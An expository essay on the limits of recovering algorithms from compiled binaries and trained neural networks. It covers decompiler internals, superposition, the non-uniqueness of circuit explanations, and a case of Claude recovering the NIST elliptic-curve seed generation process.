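# Limits on recovering algorithms from compiled programs and trained neural networks

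## Compiled programs and trained networks: the background

Reverse engineering means working out how a thing operates from the thing itself, without its designer's plans. Compiled programs and trained neural networks seem ideal for this because anyone with a copy can read every byte or number in it, run it on any input, and stop it halfway and start again. But neither comes with a statement of its algorithm, the step-by-step method by which it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody ever wrote down the network's algorithm, and although somebody did write down the program's, the copy that users receive lacks most of what the programmer wrote.

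Two questions apply to both compiled programs and trained networks. One is how much of the algorithm an analyst can recover from the program or network alone. The other is how much someone can hide from an analyst who has complete access to it. The first matters to people who study malware, maintain software whose source code is lost, or want to know why an AI system answers as it does. The second matters to sellers of copy-protected software and to anyone who fears that a network contains behaviour its maker did not disclose.

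### From source code to a binary

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, using names they choose. *Introduction to Assembly*, a Stanford lecture by Yan and Troccoli, uses a short function called `sum_array` as an example. The function takes a list `arr` and a count `nelems`, sets `sum` to zero, steps a counter `i` through the list, adds each element to `sum`, and returns the total.

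A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler has to translate it. The manual for GCC, a widely used compiler, lists the normal steps as preprocessing, compilation, assembly and linking. Preprocessing expands abbreviations and pulls in shared text. Compilation proper turns C into assembly code, a readable notation for the processor's elementary instructions. Assembly encodes those instructions as bytes, and linking joins the pieces to each other and to library code. The result is a binary, a program in the machine code that the processor runs. Disassembly translates the bytes back into assembly code, roughly one for one.

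A compiled program runs on a processor that, in most personal computers, has sixteen general-purpose registers, which are storage slots of 64 bits each. Memory is in effect one long row of numbered bytes. A single instruction adds two numbers, copies a value between a register and memory, or jumps to another instruction depending on the result of the last comparison. Yan and Troccoli point out that at this level there is no difference between a signed and an unsigned integer, or even between an integer and a memory address. Lists and records are also just neighbouring bytes.

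`sum_array` compiles to ten instructions, 28 bytes in all. The first two set the registers `eax` and `edx` to zero. The next two compare `eax` with a third register and leave the loop if `eax` has reached that register's value. Otherwise the processor reads a number from memory, at a starting address plus four times `eax`, adds it to `edx`, adds one to `eax` and jumps back. Without the C source, a reader has to infer that `edx` holds the sum and `eax` the counter. The second-to-last instruction can mislead the reader because it copies the sum into `eax`, where functions return their results, so `eax` no longer holds the counter. In a second compilation of the same C, later in the same lecture, the two registers swap roles and the loop test is at the bottom.

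Compilers also rewrite arithmetic. *Machine-Level Programming I* (McCamant, 2018) shows a function that returns `x*12`. The compiler produces one instruction that adds x to twice x, and another that shifts the result two binary places to the left, which multiplies it by four. Together they compute `x*12`, but the number 12 does not appear in either instruction.

A disassembler can still print the name `sum_array` if the compiler has left a table of function names in the file. Software companies usually remove this table, and a binary without the names of its functions and variables is called a stripped binary. When McCamant runs a disassembler on Microsoft Word's program file, the output begins with a notice that the file has no symbols, followed by instructions labeled only by address. Decompilers, which reconstruct C-like source from a binary, are meant to compensate for some of this loss.

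### From data to weights

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and how the layers connect. In a plain network, each neuron multiplies the value of each neuron in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed simple function. This function is often ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total unchanged. The weights, together with some added constants called biases, are the network's parameters, and they stay the same for every input after training. The neurons' values on a particular input are the network's activations, which change from input to input.

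Training sets the network's parameters, which start out more or less random. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. The training program computes whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

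Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study networks small enough to write out in full. One of them receives five numbers, x, squeezes them into two, h, and tries to rebuild the original five, x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of ten weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a row of five biases, for a total of fifteen parameters. The loss is L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error summed over all examples and all five positions, where Iᵢ sets how much an error in position i counts. The researchers chose the shape of the network, the data and the loss, and gradient descent set the fifteen parameters.

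The same holds for models with trillions of parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that anyone can download the parameters. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers of large systems need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

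### Why full access is not understanding

Neuroscientists would envy this degree of access. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights* that even a complete map of which neurons in a brain connect to which would not show whether a given connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. People who study artificial networks have all of this information, but no indication of what the values represent.

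A weight of 0.37 from one neuron to another specifies exactly how much the first contributes to the second, but it is useless to a reader who does not know what either neuron responds to. Machine code has a similar problem. An instruction that adds a number from memory to `edx` specifies exactly what the processor will do, but not whether the program is totalling an invoice or computing a checksum. That depends on where the numbers came from and where the total goes, which cannot be read from any single instruction.

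Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by the computations inside it. Much earlier interpretability research focused on why a model made an individual decision, for instance which parts of a picture influenced it, whereas mechanistic research focuses on how the network solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

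### Olah's comparison

The comparison between interpreting trained neural networks and reverse engineering software goes back at least to Voss and colleagues, who likened weights to compiled assembly instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah developed the comparison part by part.

| Role | Compiled program | Neural network |
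|---|---|---|
| Stored description of what to do | Binary | Parameters |
| What carries the description out | Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Working state during a run | Memory | Activations |
| Unit to which an analyst gives a meaning | Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah calls the essay an informal note on intuitions, but it makes a definite argument, which starts from the number of possible inputs. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. The number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 362,000 digits. In general, the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a function with many input dimensions by going through its cases.

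Most of those possible pictures are noise, but Olah, who was once quite invested in the idea of considering only realistic inputs, came to think that it does not help enough. Realistic inputs still vary in too many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any photograph from any side. Researchers can also study toy networks with very few inputs, but these are not the networks people care about. If they instead study only the neighbourhood of a single input, they lose generality.

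Olah argues that programmers can understand programs with astronomically many inputs because the code is a description of the program's behaviour whose size is not exponential. One `add` instruction covers all 2¹²⁸ cases of the adding function. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of everything the network does, so a person who could read them would not have to go through the inputs. The largest language models when he wrote had hundreds of billions of parameters, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and sees no reason to expect a short explanation at the end or a fixed method for reaching one.

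How far the comparison holds is disputed, but it does help identify the main difficulty. The statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, so a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one means. Olah thinks a network's activations must also be divided into units that can be understood separately, and that finding these units is arguably the central task of the field. A program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be far harder to understand than one written as a single giant function.

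### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction among its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, or in the simplest case a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that activate strongly wherever the image contains a curve in a certain orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, so "curve in this orientation" is a feature. This definition is loose. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "car or cat" would be as good a feature as "car", and Olah says it is surprisingly hard to give a satisfying definition that excludes such mixtures.

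A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour: some features, and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1 one such circuit detects cars, by combining wheels at the bottom of a window in the image with car windows at the top. (In complexity theory the same word means a network of logic gates.)

Features often do not line up with individual neurons, although there is some reason to hope they would. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in bytes instead of scattering it across separate bits. In Olah's view, functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. Yet one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this also make connections harder to analyze, because a connection between two neurons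 with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which an analyst cannot consider one at a time.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The five-number network above is a small example. It has only two slots in the middle, so if all five inputs are usually active, training keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If each input is zero most of the time, training fits all five into the two slots as partly overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but ReLU and a suitable bias can filter out much of that, and rarely active features are seldom active at the same time. Something similar seems to happen to cars in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car neuron, and in the next the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars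 and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so later layers can still tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition directly in the toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large networks, and possibly only a useful way of talking.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis means studying a program without running it, and dynamic analysis means studying it while it runs. Reading the ten instructions of `sum_array` is static. Running the function in a debugger on the list 3, 4, 5 and watching `edx` go from 0 to 3, 7 and 12 is dynamic. For most people, the dynamic approach is the quicker way to guess that `edx` is a running total. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, applies this distinction to neural networks, where static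 analysis means examining the weights and dynamic analysis means examining the model on various inputs.

Olah and colleagues did both with the curve detectors. They fed curves at many angles into the network and recorded which neurons responded. They also looked at the weights connecting simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to a curve detector, and found that the positive weights were arranged in a curve.

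Dynamic analysis covers only the inputs that were run. Static analysis could in principle cover every input, as Olah argues, but superposition makes this difficult in neural networks. When features share neurons, some of the weights between them are by-products of the sharing. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these weights as a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

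## What counts as recovering an algorithm

When analysts say they have reverse-engineered a program, they may mean any of several things, some of which require no understanding of the program. We separate five achievements because each lets the analyst do something different.

| Achievement | What it permits |
|---|---|
| A working copy | Running the program, testing it on chosen inputs, passing it on |
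| Source code with behavioural agreement | Repairing or extending the program, or moving it to another kind of processor |
| Source code that matches byte for byte | The same, with certainty that the starting point behaves exactly like the original |
| An explanation a person can use to predict behaviour | Saying what the program will do on a new input, or after a change, without running it |
| The author's purpose | Telling a mistake from a deliberate choice |

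Behavioural agreement means that the recovered code behaves the same as the original on every input tested, or on every possible input if someone has proved this. Matching decompilation, which hobbyists practise on old video games, means writing source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the original bytes.

Suppose an analyst has recovered this C function from a stripped binary, and that it compiles to exactly the original bytes:

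```
unsigned f(unsigned a) {
    unsigned b = 0;
    while (a) { a = a & (a - 1); b = b + 1; }
    return b;
}
```

The analyst now has a working copy and source that matches in every respect, but most readers still could not say what `f(1000)` returns without working through the loop. The `&` operation compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. Subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and any 0s below that into 1s, so `a & (a - 1)` is `a` with its lowest 1 erased. The loop therefore runs once for every 1 in the number. 1000 is 1111101000 in binary, so `f(1000)` returns 6, and `f` returns 1 for any power of two.

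That explanation still leaves out the author's purpose. A chess program might use this function to count pieces on the board, and a program that checks messages for errors might use it to count damaged bits. Someone who knows that `f` counts 1s can also predict every output without being able to reproduce any of the binary, so the five achievements don't form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it.

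Anyone who downloads a neural network has a working copy and, in effect, its complete source, so the only difficulty is explaining how it works.

### Programs that give the same answers

Quicksort and mergesort both put a list of numbers in order. Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind, then does the same to each part. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and merges them, always taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Their outputs are identical, so comparing outputs can't show which one a program uses, but comparing running times can. On a list of a million numbers that is already in order, a quicksort that always picks the first number makes about 500 billion comparisons, while mergesort makes at most about 20 million. Someone who wants to know why a program stalls on certain files therefore needs to know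 which algorithm it uses.

It is hard to say in general when two programs use the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule captures what people mean by this. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, so from 1071 and 462 it gets 147 in one step. The other only subtracts, and needs two steps to reach 147. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, but the difference between them disappears on a very simple machine, where the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

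Ordinary compilers can erase such differences too. The two instructions that compute `x*12` in McCamant's example could also have come from source that adds x to twice x and multiplies the sum by four. An analyst who has only the binary cannot tell which method the programmer wrote.

Blass and colleagues also describe chains of small edits that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, though no single edit clearly changes the algorithm. If every edit preserved the algorithm, the first and last programs would implement the same one, and they plainly do not.

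Other researchers have tried to work with an imperfect rule. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, accepts that deciding whether two programs share an algorithm is subjective. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers a rule that works to a reasonable degree for programs with inputs and outputs of fixed length. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, points out that identical outputs are too coarse a test and identical text too fine, since adding a comment would then create a new algorithm. (Nor can any general method decide whether two programs always give identical outputs.) The 2025 paper proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer. Quicksort and mergesort are still different algorithms, but a binary has a definite algorithm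 only down to some level of detail, which the analyst has to choose.

### Lookup tables

Some programs look up their answers in a stored table instead of computing them. If the table holds the products of all pairs of numbers up to 100, an analyst can replace it with a single multiplication, and has then learned the rule behind the entries. If it holds a telephone directory, there is probably no simpler replacement to find.

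A counting argument shows that most tables, like the directory, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different tables that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs are at least eleven bits shorter than such a table, and each can reproduce at most one table, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that short. Programmers and evolution do not pick tables at random, and the tables people care about often have patterns. But when an analyst fails to find a short algorithm, there may be none to find. For example, a network that can output people's birthdays must contain something like a table, since no rule predicts one person's birthday from another's.

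Even describing a table requires choosing a level of detail. Blass and colleagues consider a program that reaches one of 64 stored outputs through six yes-or-no tests, each chosen according to the results of the earlier ones. A second program has a separate rule for every combination of results from all 63 tests in the first program's decision tree, or 2⁶³ rules. Blass and colleagues count the two as the same algorithm if the description covers only the state before and after the step. A description must include the lookups if it is meant to show how many values the program looks up.

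### One network, thousands of circuits

The problem is worse for networks, where several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' standards for mechanistic explanations pick out a unique one. Statisticians call this property identifiability, meaning that the data allow only one value for each unknown. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every circuit.

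Researchers often look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. To test this approach, the team checked whether each possible circuit still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five did so perfectly. The team then searched each of these layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all, not counting interpretations that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1.

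The alternative is to start from a candidate algorithm, in this case a way of building XOR out of simpler gates, and look for neurons that correspond to each gate. The test is to set those neurons to the values they would have on a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Trying only two algorithms this way produced 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

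XOR has only four input cases, so an explanation has few chances to fail, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate these counts to language models. The number of explanations also fell as the team trained the same small network on more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. But in a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

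*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. Some networks are redundant, meaning they contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. In other cases, the tests are too weak to choose between explanations. More targeted interventions can help with redundancy, while weak tests call for stricter limits on what counts as an explanation.

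*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if researchers allow any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, however complicated, then under mild conditions every algorithm matches every network perfectly. Roughly, this is because the mapping can do the computing itself as long as the activations still distinguish the inputs. In the paper's experiments, even networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores. Allowing only linear mappings is sensible if networks represent features as directions in activation space, but that is itself a hypothesis.

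*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds that people who deny that such a network "really" implements the algorithm are relying on ideas about what makes an explanation good, in particular that it should generalise. Suppose a child passes a test that seems to show they have learned a general rule for comparing pairs of objects. If the child then fails with new shapes, the test did not measure what it seemed to. By this standard, the best evidence for an explanation of a network is that it correctly predicts cases not used to construct it.

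### Copying, verifying and tracing origins

A company can train a new network on another network's answers until the two respond similarly. This technique, called distillation, produces an approximate working copy without access to the original parameters, but it does not recover the algorithm. The copy's parameters are just as hard to read, and it may reach the same answers in a different way, as networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) sometimes do. It may also answer differently from the original on questions unlike those it was trained on.

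People can also verify a property without understanding the program. Anyone can confirm that the function `f` never sends data over the internet by checking that it contains no instruction that could, without knowing that `f` counts anything. Likewise, a proof that a program always puts its list in order does not establish whether the program uses quicksort or mergesort. Understanding can make proofs shorter, though. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its performance, as promising partly for this reason.

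Recovering the process that produced an artifact is another separate task, and researchers at Anthropic completed an example in October 2026. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now underlie many of the digital signatures on websites and software. The curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), where p is a large prime (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026). A public procedure derives b from a 160-bit number called the seed. Anyone could use the curves and check that b came from the seed, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

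Cryptographers had some reason to be suspicious, since the NSA had planted a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator. If the agency knew of a rare weakness in elliptic curves, it could have tried one seed after another until it got a weak curve. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds, recalled deriving them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he couldn't remember the exact words.

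Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and that the model solved it in under thirty minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The NSA's program took the output twenty bytes at a time and tried each block as a seed until the resulting curve passed certain checks. For example, the seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd block after the generator was started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a separate implementation.

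A wrong procedure would practically never reproduce a 160-bit number by chance, so there are not thousands of other explanations that fit equally well. One detail is still missing, because Valsorda could not find out why about half of the seeds that pass the known checks never appeared in the standard.

The curves haven't changed, but people now have better reason to trust them. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so even if the NSA had chosen freely among all starting times in 1997 and 1998, and among the first sixteen usable seeds for each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The best-known proposal for planting a weakness required 2⁷⁰. Everyone knew the algorithm for the curves, but hardly anyone knew the process behind the seeds. Neural networks present the opposite problem, because engineers know the training process but not the algorithm.

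### Whether a network has a correct answer

Researchers can check a decompiler's output against the programmer's source code if they have it. A trained network has no such source code, so it is not obvious what a correct explanation must match.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks develop internal structures that compress information about the world as they learn to generalise, and that good explanations uncover these structures. On this view, conflicting explanations are a serious problem. They cite two research teams that published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but were inconsistent. They would give most weight to simplicity, success on new observations, and how hard it is to adjust an explanation to fit contrary evidence when choosing between such explanations.

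Others doubt that there is one correct answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network has mechanisms at several levels, none more real than the rest, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing it up by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

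Both views can accept that the parameters determine exactly what would happen if someone changed any given activation. They disagree about whether one simplified description of all those facts is the right one. This is hard to settle while the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, a gap noted in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Existing definitions often give only a yes-or-no answer, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises because explanations can be partly right. It suggests measuring distances instead, much as the 2025 proposal for comparing programs does.

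Even someone who doesn't expect a single correct explanation sometimes has to compare competing ones, because two explanations may match on every input tried so far but differ on the next. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to make the network smaller, but someone who wants to know how it will behave in untested situations has to find an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

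## What compilation removes and how a decompiler rebuilds it

One way to see what compilation removes is to compile a function, decompile it and compare the result with the source. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, did this with functions from open-source C projects and sorted the differences into fifteen classes. One function, `cbor_encoder_init`, fills in a record named `encoder`, and one of its lines sets the record's `end` field to `buffer + size`. After decompilation the line reads

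`*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`

This adds the second and third arguments and stores the sum as an eight-byte value, eight bytes past the address `a1`. Compilation preserved the addition but removed the names, and nothing on the line indicates that `a1` is the address of a record with a field called `end`.

| In the source | In a stripped binary |
|---|---|
| Names of variables and functions | Registers and addresses |
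| Comments | Nothing |
| Types, such as signed integer or character | Sizes in bytes, and whatever the choice of instruction implies |
| Records and arrays | Distances from a starting address |
| `if`, `while`, `for` and `switch` | Comparisons and jumps |
| Named constants | Plain numbers |
| A call to a function that the compiler has inlined | A copy of that function's instructions inside the caller |

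The compiler drops all this because the processor doesn't need it. The compiler must keep the exact operations, or others with the same effect, and the numbers and text they work on. Names of functions in shared libraries usually remain too, since the operating system needs them to connect the program to the library. Java compilers keep much more, and Dramko and colleagues found few defects to classify in decompiled Java.

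A decompiler has to infer what compilation removes. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the first decompilers to the 1960s and the usual design to the 1990s, when researchers began to organise decompilers in stages, like compilers. Two widely used examples are Hex-Rays, which is commercial, and Ghidra, which the NSA publishes for free.

### From bytes to simple operations

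A decompiler first disassembles the program, which requires inferring which bytes are instructions. According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine*, the tool starts at a function's first address, decodes the instruction there, notes every address that could come next, and repeats this for each new address until none remain. This can fail if the program computes an address while it runs, or if data is mixed in with the instructions. On processors whose instructions vary in length, a tool that starts one byte too late may produce a different listing that still looks valid. Disassembly is undecidable, according to *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (2026), so no tool can disassemble every program correctly.

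The next step, lifting, translates the instructions into an intermediate language of very simple operations. Ghidra's is called p-code and Hex-Rays' is called microcode. Later stages can then work in much the same way for any processor. The Hex-Rays developer Guilfanov (2018), in *Decompiler internals*, follows four instructions through the process:

```
mov eax, [ebx+4]    ; eax = the number stored at address ebx + 4
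mov dl, [eax+1]     ; dl = the byte stored at address eax + 1
sub dl, 61h         ; subtract 97, the code for the letter a
jz  target          ; jump if the result was zero
```

These become twenty microinstructions. The subtraction accounts for seven because it also sets five flags, one-bit registers that record properties of the result, such as whether it was zero or negative. Lifting fails where an instruction has no equivalent in the intermediate language. Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts* explains that the tool tracks the values that go into and come out of such an instruction, but not what the instruction does to them.

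The decompiler then divides the code into basic blocks, stretches of code that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. It uses the jump targets to draw an arrow from each block to every block that may run next, which gives the control-flow graph. Computed targets are again difficult, and they are common because compilers often turn a `switch` statement into a jump through a table of addresses. If the tool misses a target, part of the function may disappear from the output. An analysis that accepts more possible targets can add arrows that no run would follow. Abusabha and Hwang also describe this trade-off.

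### Following the data

Most of the tidying depends on data-flow analysis, which works out where a program sets and uses each value. To make this easier, Ghidra treats every write to a register as a new variable. In `sum_array`, `eax` holds the counter and later the result, and the decompiler can treat them as separate variables.

In Guilfanov's example, the final jump reads only the zero flag. Nothing reads the other four flags, so Hex-Rays can delete the operations that set them. Where an operation only copies a value, Hex-Rays can use the original instead. The twenty microinstructions shrink to nine, then three, then one, which becomes the C line `if ( argv[1][1] == 'a' )`. This line tests whether the second character of the program's first command-line argument is an "a".

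A decompiler can also use data flow to infer a function's inputs and outputs. If a function uses a register before setting it, the register probably holds an argument. If the function sets a register and doesn't use it again before ending, the register may hold the return value. This second rule may explain why the decompiled version of `cbor_encoder_init` wrongly returns `a1`, when the source function returns nothing. The address in `a1` was presumably still in the register used for return values.

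Memory is harder to follow than registers. Suppose a function stores 1 in a local variable and then writes to an address it received from elsewhere. The variable still holds 1 unless that address is the variable's own. Guilfanov acknowledges that a decompiler cannot rule this out in general and has to make assumptions. If an assumption is wrong, the output may show a constant where the program has a changing value.

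The decompiler also simplifies expressions with rewriting rules. Hex-Rays has hundreds of them. One replaces `(x<<n)-x`, which shifts x left by n places and then subtracts x, with x × (2ⁿ − 1). One rewrite often makes another possible. Some references to local variables also become clear only after other code has been simplified, so Ghidra may have to repeat this part of the process several times.

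### Recovering a division by ten

Some rules undo optimisations that have made the programmer's arithmetic unrecognisable. Division is slow: on the Intel Pentium of 1993, dividing one 32-bit number by another took 46 clock cycles and multiplying them took 10. These figures come from Granlund and Montgomery (1994), in *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication*, who showed how a compiler can replace division by any fixed number with a multiplication and a few cheap operations. For an unsigned 32-bit number n, the compiler can replace n / 10 with

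(n × 3,435,973,837) >> 35

The `>> 35` shifts the product right by 35 bits, which divides it by 2³⁵, or 34,359,738,368, and drops the remainder. If n is 123, the product is 422,624,781,951. That equals 12 × 2³⁵ plus 10,307,921,535, so the result is 12, the correct quotient.

The trick works because the multiplier divided by 2³⁵ is very slightly more than a tenth. Ten times the multiplier is 2³⁵ + 2, so before rounding down the processor has in effect computed

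n × 3,435,973,837 / 2³⁵ = n/10 + n/(5 × 2³⁵)

Since n is less than 2³², the second term is less than 1/40. The fractional part of n/10 is at most 9/10, so the error is too small to carry the result up to the next whole number. Granlund and Montgomery prove this in general. A multiplier m and a shift of 32 + k bits give the right quotient for a divisor d and every 32-bit n if

2³²⁺ᵏ ≤ m × d ≤ 2³²⁺ᵏ + 2ᵏ

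In the example k is 3, and 2³⁵ + 2 lies between 2³⁵ and 2³⁵ + 8.

The number 10 doesn't appear in any of the instructions, but a decompiler can calculate it. Ghidra's *RuleDivOpt Class Reference* documents a rule that looks for a value multiplied by a constant y and shifted right by s bits, then computes 2ˢ / (y − 1). Here, this means dividing 34,359,738,368 by 3,435,973,836, which gives 10 with a remainder of 8. If the numbers pass some further checks, Ghidra replaces the multiplication and shift with a division by 10. Without the subtraction of 1, the result would be about 9.9999999994, which rounds down to 9.

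The open-source tool angr divides by y itself, then converts the quotient to an integer in two ways. One rounds it to five or six decimal places and drops the fraction, and the other rounds it down and adds one. The tool accepts the pattern only if the two results agree, and here both are 10. If a program multiplied by 3,000,000,000 and shifted by 35 for a purpose other than division, the results would be 11 and 12, and angr would not convert the multiplication to a division.

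A decompiler can't recognize a pattern if it has no rule for it. In *Recognize compiler integer division patterns with magic constants*, a user reports that Ghidra 9.0.4 decompiled a division by 100 as a multiplication by `0x51eb851f` and a shift.

Compilers also keep changing the instructions they use to divide by a constant. For about 23% of divisors, including 7, the multiplier needs 33 bits, and in March 2026 the major compilers still handled these with a longer sequence of instructions. *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets* (Mitsunari and Hoshino, 2026) showed that a single multiplication by a 64-bit constant is enough on current processors. LLVM, which the Clang compiler is built on, has adopted this method. To divide by 7, the compiled program now multiplies by 2,635,249,153,617,166,336 and keeps the upper 64 bits of the 128-bit product. The formula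 in Ghidra's documentation gives slightly less than 7 for this constant, which rounds down to 6, so a decompiler that relied on the formula alone would miss the division or print the wrong divisor.

As with `x*12`, different source code can compile to the same instructions, so the decompiler may print a division where the programmer wrote a multiplication and a shift.

### Variables and types

Because every write creates a new variable, the decompiler now has far more variables than the programmer did. Ghidra has to merge some of them, for example when two branches set the same register and then rejoin. It merges others speculatively if they have the same type and are never in use at the same time. When a speculative merge is wrong, two unrelated quantities look like one variable that changes purpose partway through the function.

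A decompiler infers some types from the instructions. A floating-point addition implies floating-point numbers, and a value that the program uses as an address is probably a pointer. Calls to known library functions also provide evidence, because published header files list the types of those functions' arguments. The decompiler then applies each type it identifies to connected variables.

But programs with different types can compile to identical bytes, so this evidence doesn't always determine the types. In an example from Dramko and colleagues, a decompiler shows a closing brace followed by a line break as the number 2685. The two characters have the codes 125 and 10 and occupy neighbouring bytes, so read as a single integer they give 125 + 10 × 256 = 2685. In another example, the decompiler treats an array of four-byte integers as an array of single bytes and adds a multiplication by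 4 to compensate. If an analyst supplies the correct types, a decompiler can repair many such lines automatically.

### Loops, branches and printed code

The function is still a graph of blocks at this point. Structuring turns the graph into loops and branches by matching parts of it to known shapes. For instance, if two routes leave a block, pass through separate blocks and meet again, the original was probably an `if` with an `else`. An arrow back to an earlier block suggests a loop. When no shape fits, many decompilers print a `goto`, a jump to a labeled line.

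Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, traced unwanted gotos to compiler optimisations, some of which GCC applies even when the user has turned optimisation off. One of their examples, based on the Linux job scheduler, has roughly this form:

```
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode == EARLY) goto cleanup;
    advance();
}
refresh();
if (fast) unlock();
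cleanup: ...
```

If the first test succeeds, `fast` must be true, so the later test of `fast` is unnecessary on that path. GCC therefore gives that path its own copy of the call to `refresh()`, which leads straight to `unlock()`. The resulting graph doesn't match any of the usual shapes.

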